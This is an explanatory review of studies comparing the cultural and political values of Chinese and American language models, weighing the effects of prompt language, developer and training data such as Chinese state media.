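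Negru and colleagues find that Qwen closely matches Chinese values, while DeepSeek resembles the American models in its low acceptance of hierarchy and is the most indulgent of the four models. They suggest that DeepSeek may reflect the egalitarian side of Chinese socialism, or that its developers may have had an international audience in mind. Qwen's match is only relative, because its score for accepting unequal power is the highest of the four but still slightly below zero, on the egalitarian side of the scale.

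The scoring has weaknesses too. The four model families that answered the statements were also used to score what agreement with each one meant. Four people checked a sample, and their combined scores were fairly close to the models', but on three of the six dimensions their individual scores differed from one another by more than a point on average. The checkers had American and European backgrounds, and no Chinese speaker reviewed the machine translations.

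The difference between Chinese and American models can also reverse depending on the subject. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four American models on moral dilemmas in Mandarin. DeepSeek rated questionable behaviour as less acceptable than the American models did in dilemmas about institutions (an average of 2.36 against 2.84), but more acceptable in dilemmas between individuals (2.12 against 1.79). In a second study with other scenarios and model versions, DeepSeek was again harsher in the institutional dilemmas, but the difference in dilemmas between individuals mostly disappeared. A general Chinese preference for harmony would not easily explain this pattern, which the paper tentatively attributes to content moderation tied to particular scenarios.

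### Studies that find no divide

In *Divergence or Fusion?*, Ma, Tong and colleagues asked 11 Chinese and nine American models to rank 25 values and found no significant difference between the two groups on any of five broad dimensions. Both groups ranked safety and accuracy near the top and personal values such as pleasure near the bottom. When the researchers clustered the models by the similarity of their rankings, the clusters mixed Chinese and American models.

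The choice of values may partly explain why this result appears to directly contradict Kan and colleagues. Ma and colleagues designed their list for AI systems, so it includes helpfulness, efficiency and logic, which every developer wants in an assistant. Models could agree about those and still disagree about autonomy and harmony. Averaging five values into each dimension could also hide differences on individual values, and a comparison of 20 models could miss a modest effect.

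In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied psychological style instead of moral values. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, using each company's image generator for the drawing tasks. The two companies' systems differed in the expected direction on seven of 18 measures and contradicted the human pattern on nine. For instance, East Asians tend to include more objects when they draw a landscape, but in this study the American system included more. The study compared only two companies' products, so it can't show how Chinese and American models differ in general, but it does show that a difference between a Chinese and an American model need not match the difference between people in the two countries.

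### Both findings on one scale

Suppose a scale runs from 0, the average American answer, to 10, the average Chinese answer, with American models at 1 and Chinese models at 3. In this invented example, two conclusions that seem opposite are both right. Chinese models are closer to the average Chinese answer than American models are, and both groups of models are closer to the average American answer than to the Chinese one.

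| | Position | Distance from Americans | Distance from Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Chinese models | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Comparing only the models shows that the Chinese ones lean two points further toward Chinese values, which is the kind of result Kan and colleagues report. Comparing the models with people shows that both Chinese and American models are much closer to Americans, which is the kind of result Haslett and colleagues report. The two results can both be correct because they come from different comparisons.

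The combined comparison by Negru and colleagues can't establish that Chinese models are close to Chinese people, even if it gets the direction right. It removes the questions on which the models agree and stretches the remaining scores, which can make positions 1 and 3 look like opposite ends of the scale.

The invented two-point difference is larger than Haslett and colleagues' WVS result suggests. If we roughly convert their similarity gap to a distance on this scale and keep the American models at 1, the Chinese models would be at about 1.4. Other surveys could easily give a larger difference, because the result depends on which questions they include.

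### Close to Americans, or just less far away?

Real values vary along many dimensions, and a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people without being close to either. Put a Chinese model at 3 on the same scale, then move it 10 points away at a right angle, along some second dimension on which Americans and Chinese people agree. Its distances become

from Americans: √(3² + 10²) ≈ 10.4

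from Chinese people: √(7² + 10²) ≈ 12.2

The model still counts as "more American", but it has little in common with Americans.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in the same ten-dimensional space of basic values as about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

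DeepSeek's chat model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were each between 0.92 and 0.95 from the global human average, while the typical distance between people was 0.53. All three were closest to the rarest of the five human types that the researchers identified. This type combines high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction, and about one in ten respondents belonged to it.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, distance from the human average doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.54 from the average, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51. Claude's distance was closer to Doubao's than to GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues describe advanced models as converging on a narrow core of idealised values, but these figures are consistent with considerable variety.

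Models may also represent East Asians better than the comparison with Americans suggests, since a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be closer to Chinese people than to much of the rest of the world. *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, found a bias toward WEIRD populations but reported that models represented some non-Western populations, including those of East Asia and Russia, relatively well. Two members of that team also worked on the study by Haslett and colleagues.

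### How much weight the survey result can bear

The 19 WVS questions all ask whether an action is justifiable, and they leave out parts of morality, including most of what people mean by duty to parents or respect for teachers. The MFQ-2 covers more of morality, but its Chinese benchmark is less reliable, because the average Chinese answer pattern was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

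One possible reason is that Chinese respondents varied more in their answers to the MFQ-2, so any single pattern of answers, even their own average, would match them less closely as individuals. Part of the 0.18 gap would then reflect variety among Chinese people rather than an American skew in the models. This can't explain the whole gap, because all twenty models leaned further toward Americans than the Chinese average did. The direction of the skew is therefore fairly secure, but its size is hard to interpret on the MFQ-2, a problem the WVS doesn't have.

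Refusals affect the WVS results more. The five models missing from the main comparison were Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and DeepSeek-V2. Three of the five answered when given a persona, and the skew still came from the same questions, so including the missing models probably would not have reversed the result.

Differences between Chinese and American models can almost disappear when the questions change. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, wrote dilemmas about the 12 "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, which include patriotism, harmony, freedom and the rule of law. When the dilemmas were in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had an average support score of 89.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.5. However, the two Qwen models in the main comparison supported freedom less than Llama did.

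Llama's high scores are weak evidence that its values are Chinese. In each dilemma, the alternative to the approved choice favoured short-term or personal gain. Most people would at least say they prefer integrity, and most models would give the same answer. Questions about homosexuality or corporal punishment distinguish populations much better, because socially accepted views on them differ between countries.

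### What newer models show

The newest models in Haslett and colleagues' study, such as Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, date from mid-2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is a test in which *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). The investor Tunguz reports that most of them fell in the half of the survey's values map that represents self-expression and individualism rather than survival and collective basic needs.

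A model's country of origin predicted its position within that half poorly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together, as were the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the scale from traditional to secular values. These results are consistent with models from different countries sharing a broad lean, with large differences between individual models. They don't directly test whether the models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

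*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) used the same kind of map for 12 models, most of them small. The ten that answered enough questions, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expressive half. The Chinese models averaged about 2.8 on the self-expression axis, and the five American ones averaged about 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.28, was less self-expressive than any of the Chinese models.

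These positions are rough. Changing only the tone of the instructions, for example from neutral to combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, many times the difference between the two national averages. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, answers varied more across rewordings and repetitions than between models. All the questions were in English, which may have hidden some differences.

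Studies of even newer models often measure something other than the models' cultural defaults. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus could portray the values of 40 countries.

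## Which matters more, who built the model or the language of the question?

On most measures researchers have tried, changing the language of a question changes the answer more than switching to a model from another country does. The moral surveys fit this pattern, and in Haslett and colleagues' World Values Survey results, switching from English to Chinese reduced the skew toward Americans more than twice as much as switching from an American to a Chinese model. Political questions produce larger differences, and on some of them the choice of model matters more than the language.

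Separating the developer's influence from the influence of the question's language requires a crossed design, in which models from several countries answer the same questions in several languages. Comparing DeepSeek in Chinese with ChatGPT in English changes both the developer and the language, so a difference in their answers could come from either.

### How models describe political figures

In a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They first asked each model for information about a person, such as Edward Snowden, the former American contractor who leaked details of government surveillance. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought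 of the person, with five possible answers from "very negative" to "very positive". This method avoids asking models for their own opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its English description of Snowden as neutral.

The researchers also labelled each person with tags adapted from a project that classifies party manifestos. There are 61 tags, such as a positive or a negative attitude to the European Union. Ratings run from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) in steps of 0.25. If a model answering in Russian rated four critics of the EU at 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, its score for the negative-attitude tag would be the average, 0.56. The researchers treat each combination of model and language as a separate respondent with its own 61 scores.

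The researchers mapped the respondents using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which respondents differ most, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell toward the progressive end of the first axis, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian toward the nationalist end.

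The 54.7% figure is the share of variation along one ideological line, not the effect of language alone. Both language and origin move respondents along that line, and Buyl and colleagues did not calculate how much each contributes. They also queried each model only in languages it supports, so the average for each language may come from a different set of models.

On average, prompts in Chinese produced more favourable descriptions of people who support the Chinese state than prompts in other languages did, and prompts in Russian produced more favourable descriptions of people who support Russia or criticise the West. Results for English, French and Spanish were very similar. Grouping the models by their developers' region gave broadly the same divisions, and models from Arab countries differed most from the others.

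The study's most striking contrast is between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. This is a reasonable picture of what users in the two countries would read if they use local models in their own language. Because the developer and the language both differ, the comparison can't show which is responsible.

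Comparisons within one country give better evidence that developers matter, because they hold the language fixed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The makers' politics do not obviously explain this grouping.

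Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market, while Alibaba aims to do well on international leaderboards. They chose both pairs because the models were far apart on the map, so these contrasts show the range within a country but overstate the typical difference.

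The rating stage also has a weakness, because the same model writes and rates each description in the same language. If it treated "controversial" as mild criticism in English but strong criticism in Arabic, its ratings of a politician would seem to show a difference in opinion between the languages, even if the two descriptions matched word for word. Subtracting each language's average doesn't remove a shift that affects only some kinds of people.

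The models date from 2024. The study's title refers to "the ideology of their creators", which goes further than its evidence, because the researchers did not try to identify causes. Either a developer's deliberate tuning or its choice of training text, including how much state media that text contains, could produce the same pattern.

### Political issues in English and Chinese

A fully crossed comparison comes from Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They took 60 political issues from news coverage, half concerning the United States and half China, and inserted them into 100 realistic requests, such as writing a letter to one's boss or outlining a report. With three ways of framing each issue and two languages, this gives

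60 issues × 100 requests × 3 framings × 2 languages = 36,000 prompts.

Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) answered all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as only supportive, mostly supportive, neutral, mostly critical, only critical or a refusal. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 500 texts.

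Neutral was the most common label for every model in both languages. The figures below show the share of texts that were mostly or only critical of the issue, averaged from Lim and Röttger's results for the two models from each country.

| | American models, English | American models, Chinese | Chinese models, English | Chinese models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-related issues | 37% | 25% | 31% | 13% |
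| US-related issues | 14% | 12% | 19% | 30% |

The effect of language is the average change when the language switches and the models stay the same. The effect of origin is the average change when the models switch and the language stays the same. For China-related issues,

effect of language = ((37 − 25) + (31 − 13)) / 2 = 15 points

effect of origin = ((37 − 31) + (25 − 13)) / 2 = 9 points

For US-related issues, the same calculation gives 4.5 points for language and 11.5 for origin, so the order reverses.

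The average of 4.5 also combines changes in opposite directions. On US-related issues, switching to Chinese made the Chinese models considerably more critical and the American models slightly less so. The effect of language therefore depends on who built the model, and the gap between American and Chinese models on those issues is largest when both answer in Chinese.

These percentages are a rough guide, because criticism doesn't favour the same side on every issue. The US-related list includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text critical of that cooperation would favour the American side. Lim and Röttger avoid this problem by comparing the full distribution of labels for one issue at a time. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of texts have the same distribution and rises as the distributions differ. Averaged over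 issues, the divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between origins, so the effect of language was only about a fifth larger.

Language mattered most for Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. On Xi's governance, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Qwen-3 was more positive than GPT-4o-mini in both languages, but the difference between languages was larger than the difference between models. The model's origin mattered more for US influence in Latin America, US economic policy and the American response to natural disasters, though language had more effect on some US topics, such as sports governance.

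The language of the question had more effect than the model's origin on China-related issues, but origin still mattered. Chinese and American models disagreed considerably about some of the most sensitive of these issues, including the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet.

Lim and Röttger suggest that Chinese and English training texts present different perspectives. The gap is probably wider for texts about Xi or the pandemic than for texts about American disaster relief, which could explain why language matters more for China and origin more for the United States. Lim and Röttger couldn't test this explanation because developers don't disclose enough about their data.

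Models from the same country also differed considerably. On China-related issues in Chinese, 33% of Llama's texts were critical, compared with 18% of GPT-4o-mini's. This 15-point gap between two American models is larger than the 12-point gap between the American and Chinese averages.

### Psychological tests in two languages

Political stances might change with language because each language has its own news sources. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, looked for a broader shift by testing two traits on which Americans and Chinese people tend to differ. The first is whether a person is independent, putting personal goals first, or interdependent, giving more weight to relationships and group norms. The second is whether a person thinks analytically, concentrating on separate objects and formal logic, or holistically, paying more attention to context.

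*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. In one test, the models chose between pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap to represent how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. Both models chose more overlap in Chinese. In another, they judged an argument that is valid but absurd: everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. They accepted the logic more often in English and rejected the conclusion more often in Chinese.

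The shift also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the example of an insurance company choosing between two slogans. GPT preferred the one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English and the one about the customer's family when asked in Chinese.

A persona prompt had much the same effect as a change of language. When told in English that they were an average person born and living in China, the models gave more interdependent and holistic answers, which closely resembled their answers to Chinese prompts. Persona and language also had effects of similar size in Haslett and colleagues' surveys.

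This affects people whose language and culture don't match the pairing Lu and colleagues tested. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) quotes Zhang on Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English in societies that are more collectivist than the United States. If English brings out American assumptions, these users will get them without choosing them.

Lu and colleagues describe the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but those standards come from studies of people. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. If a model rates a statement 5.0 in English and 5.2 in Chinese, and its answers spread by 0.2 from run to run, the effect size is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, which counts as large. Among people whose answers spread by 1.5 points, the same difference would give 0.13, which is very small.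 Running one question a hundred times also cannot establish that other questions would show the same difference.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, make a related criticism. The original study's tasks had only 4 to 12 questions each, and its researchers did not release them. Sun and Wang wrote between 30 and 60 new items for each of four experiments and tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Neither prompt language nor model origin had a significant overall effect in any experiment. Sun and Wang sent their objections to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. The journal replied that the objections did not challenge the study's conclusions enough.

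Their replication isn't a clean test either. In the experiment on whether people's behaviour reflects their personality or their situation, they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. That instruction can make English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed much of the effect they were looking for. GPT, ERNIE and Qwen still gave significantly different answers in the two languages. Across the four experiments, 7 of the 32 combinations of model and task showed a significant language effect, compared with the one or two expected by chance. These effects were scattered, which is evidence against a stable "Chinese" style of thinking but not against an effect of language on particular tasks.

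The two-company study by Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Changing the language shifted answers in the same direction as the human difference on eight of 18 measures, in the opposite direction on seven, and not significantly on three. Answers shifted in the expected direction on both measures of how models explain behaviour. But when the models described a picture, English prompts produced more background detail than Chinese prompts, the reverse of what psychologists find among people. It is fairly safe to say that language can change these answers, but much less safe to predict the direction from the psychology of its speakers.

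### Eleven models in sixteen languages

English and Chinese might be an unusual pair to compare, because the United States and China are political rivals. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages, including Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Greek, on 14 topics ranging from democracy and immigration to public transport.

For every combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages arguing for a position, ten against it and ten neutral. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's own supporting passages from its opposing ones, then used it to score the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (opposing) to +1 (supporting). The average score, called the "neutral point", shows whether supposedly balanced writing falls closer to one side.

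Across the full set of 2,464 combinations, language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 26% | 3.1% |
| Everything related to the model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences among passages within one combination | | 88% |

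The last column shows that most of the variation came from differences between prompts within a single combination of model, language and topic, such as whether a prompt asked for an editorial or a report. One neutral passage is therefore very weak evidence of a model's usual position, and language's fivefold advantage over model appears only in averages.

Nearly all of the effect of language depended on the topic. A language that moved neutral passages toward the supporting side on one topic could move them the other way on another, so neither Arabic nor Russian answers were generally more conservative. Language made the most difference on democracy and gender, and the least on renewable energy.

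The models shared much of this pattern. The average of ten models' results had a correlation of 0.61 with the eleventh's, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise. So switching to another company's model will often leave the effect of language in place. But the pattern matched known cultural differences no better than chance, whether Amayuelas and colleagues compared it with measures of cultural values or with a well-known division of the world into civilisations.

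Translation may explain part of the language effect. Claude Opus 4.7 translated all the prompt phrases once, and every model received the same translations, so a slightly slanted Thai phrase would affect all eleven models alike. To gauge the possible size of this problem, the researchers compared neutral phrases with nearly the same meaning, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the phrase moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Slight differences in translation would need to have a considerably larger effect than switching between near-synonyms to explain the whole language effect. But switching between near-synonyms still moved the neutral point about twice as far as changing the model did.

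The study provides less evidence about country of origin than about choice of model, because only two of the 11 models were Chinese. It also included no topics about a particular government, although Lim and Röttger's results suggest that differences by origin should be easiest to find in disputes involving China or the United States.

The measure also misses some differences that users would notice. It scores a model's neutral writing by where it falls between that model's own arguments for and against, and those arguments can differ between models. If one model's arguments on both sides of immigration are much more favourable to immigrants than another's, both models still score about 0 when their neutral articles fall halfway between their own two sides.

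Yes-or-no votes give a different result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had eight models vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. The effect of language was statistically significant only for Llama and Mistral.

On this test, the choice of model usually mattered more than the language. In German, the share of "yes" votes ranged from 6% for Grok to 65% for Llama, a 59-point gap between two American models. The two Chinese models were in the middle of the range, at 45% and 54%. For six of the eight models, changing the language moved the share by no more than 14 points. Mistral was the main exception, with 17% "yes" in German and 82% in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals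 as "no" would lower its Romansh share to about 48%.

### Tone, stance, approval and refusal

These studies disagree partly because they differ in what they count as a different answer. Suppose someone asks a model in Hindi, and then in Russian, for an opinion on a business plan. Both answers might advise against the plan, but the Hindi one might begin with praise and the Russian one with a list of errors. A study of stance would then record no difference, while a study of tone would record a large one.

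The best evidence on tone comes from real conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. Software labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, and a statistical method reduced these to four scales. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, politeness and affirmation of the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often questioned assumptions and asked for evidence.

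On the other scales, answers were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Dutch, Claude was especially open about its own errors, and in Indonesian it leaned most toward polished, confident results.

Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed, so the differences are less likely to come from, for example, Hindi speakers bringing more personal problems. But the researchers compared different people's conversations, so differences in how people ask may remain. Lim and Röttger avoided this by putting the same requests to each model in both languages. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias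 with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out. It doesn't know what causes the differences, or how many of them users would want.

The study can't compare countries because Anthropic built all three models, but it does show that models from one company can differ in manner. On the scale from deference to caution, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores for each model's conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

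Buyl and colleagues' study measured approval of named people. Both the developer and the language of the question could have a stronger influence there than in a test of general topics. Governments and companies have more reason to care how a model describes a dissident than how it describes public transport, and the available texts about a dissident may vary more between languages. Refusals may depend more on a company's rules, though in Lim and Röttger's study they made up at most 5.3% of a model's texts on either set of issues, a rate Qwen-3 reached on China-related issues in Chinese.

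The choice of models and languages also affects the result, because a factor can explain variation only if it varies within the sample. Buyl and colleagues included two models built mainly for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, which were at the far nationalist end of their map. Adding several such models to the 11 in *Clash of Languages* might well increase the share of variation that the choice of model explains. Testing only in English, French and Spanish, in which the models described political figures so similarly, would probably reduce the share that language explains.

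## Where in a model's making does the bias arise?

A model can answer the same question differently in Chinese and English only if training has associated different content with each language. Much of this association forms during pretraining. Post-training then shapes the answers, and some developers also train on answers from a competitor's model.

These influences are hard to separate in commercial models because companies publish little about their data. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models, which researchers can retrain or compare at different stages of training.

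### How much of the text is English?

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. A snapshot from late 2025 was 44.8% English, according to figures collected by Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* No other language they list exceeded about 6%, and a language's share had little to do with how many people speak it.

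| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| German | 134 | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

Per speaker, German has about 140 times as much text in the archive as Hindi.

Other counts of English on the web vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) estimates that 22% of pages on a million of the most visited sites are in English. OBDILCI, which studies linguistic diversity online, argues that earlier methods overlooked multilingual sites and so overstated English's share. The Common Crawl figure is the most relevant to training, but it is only a guide because developers filter the archive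 and add other sources.

A large share of English text could affect answers in other languages too. Veselovsky and colleagues compare the effect to an accent. Just as people carry habits from their native language into languages they learn later, models often give English-centred answers when they write in another language. One example is GPT-4o's orange pumpkin in its answer to a Japanese question.

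### Chinese state media in the training text

The amount of text in a language doesn't show who wrote it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments that control their own country's media also influence models built elsewhere, because the media text ends up in the training data. They changed a model's training data and observed the result in only one of the paper's six studies.

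In the first study, which is descriptive, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for documents that shared five-word sequences with Chinese state-coordinated media (news that the government scripted or curated). About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. This higher figure probably matters more for political answers, because most of the other documents have little to do with politics.

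Much of this text doesn't come directly from official outlets. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how official phrases spread through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who excluded the websites of state newspapers would probably still collect many copies of their articles.

Commercial developers might have filtered such copies out, so the second study looked for traces of them in finished models. The researchers gave each model the first half of distinctive phrases and checked whether it could complete them. Commercial models completed 3–10% of the phrases from state-coordinated media, matching or exceeding the rate for phrases from general web text.

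The test counts an ending as memorised if the edits needed to correct it amount to less than 40% of its length, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' companion website. An ending with three wrong characters in ten would therefore pass. The test also can't show where a model learned a phrase. A slogan, for example, could have come from an article criticising it.

Newer models completed more of the phrases, possibly in part because the researchers gave them stricter instructions to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers.

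### An experiment with Llama 2

The third study tests cause and effect directly. Waight and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and continued pretraining it on news scripted by the Chinese state. They compared its answers with those of a copy without this extra training. After only 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese about China almost 80% of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

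The researchers give an example in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. When they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The retrained model answered that China is a democracy and described its socialist system as a form of democratic government.

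The researchers also trained copies of the model on two other kinds of Chinese text: news from state-controlled outlets that the government had not scripted, and ordinary web text from CulturaX. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that both made the model more favourable to the government, though scripted news had the strongest effect. Ordinary Chinese web text would therefore have produced part of the rise from 50% to almost 80% seen with the scripted articles.

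At least two things could explain this. Ordinary web text includes copies of state news, and it may contain little criticism of the government because censors have removed it. The experiment only tests what happens when developers add favourable text, so it can't show how a model would answer if Chinese journalists had been free to publish critical articles.

The experiment also doesn't show how much state media has changed the answers of commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude, only that it can change a model's answers. The researchers point out in Good Authority that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. This copy of Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles at the very end of pretraining, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix such articles into a much larger body of text.

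The extra Chinese articles also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, because they share many tokens, the fragments into which models break text. English answers changed less than Chinese ones. If commercial models learned from the same kind of news, they should therefore describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

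### What commercial models answer

The fourth and fifth studies tested this prediction. Nine people compared pairs of answers to the same question, one given in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Fortune (2026) reports that when language models did the rating, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers also found the pattern with questions that real users had asked and with questions about Russia or North Korea.

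These audits are good evidence that language changes the answer, because the researchers asked the same model the same question in both languages. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody varied the training data of the commercial models, and Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides the amount of state media.

The sixth study compared 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly in that country, so each language could be linked to one government. The researchers used 6,051 prompts to test whether answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. The difference was larger for countries with less press freedom. For countries with a free press there was little difference, and for some of these the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

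The researchers acknowledge that this result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in wealth, how much their people publish online and how well models handle their languages. But explanations based on China alone can't easily account for the same pattern across dozens of other countries.

### Does the result hold for newer models?

By the time the paper appeared, developers had retired most of the models it tested, so the researchers repeated the audits on newer ones. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each answered 828 political questions in English and Chinese, and a panel of six language models compared the answers after translation. All nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese than in English.

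DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between the two languages, with the Chinese answer judged more favourable to China 59% of the time, because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models in the same language, ranks DeepSeek as the most pro-China of the nine in both English and Chinese. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model, which means its answer would be judged more favourable in about 98% of comparisons with an average model.

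A model with a small language gap can therefore still lean strongly toward a government. DeepSeek's English answers need a further explanation, since the other models could have learned from much of the same public Chinese text. Its developer may have chosen different pretraining data or trained the model differently afterwards, but the audit can't show which.

The re-run treats refusals differently from the original paper, so it is not a strict repetition. The original paper sent refusals to the judges like any other answer, and they usually lost to substantive ones. The re-run leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. This affects some models much more than others. *Cross-National Audit* reports that, in the comparison across countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. If a model mostly refuses the questions where its answers differ most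 between languages, leaving them out could hide part of the gap.

Together, the six studies make it likely that state media influences commercial models through their training data. The researchers did not test this directly by training a commercial model once with the state text and once without it. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence language models, but a government that controls its newspapers to influence its own citizens could affect foreign chatbots without intending to.

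### Why Japan keeps coming up

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for a much less political kind of bias. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what traditional dances exist or what values shape family life, without mentioning any country. They translated these into 24 languages, which gave 31,680 questions, and put them to eight models from American, Chinese, French and Canadian companies. They told each model to choose a place and answer briefly. Another model then identified the countries in the answers.

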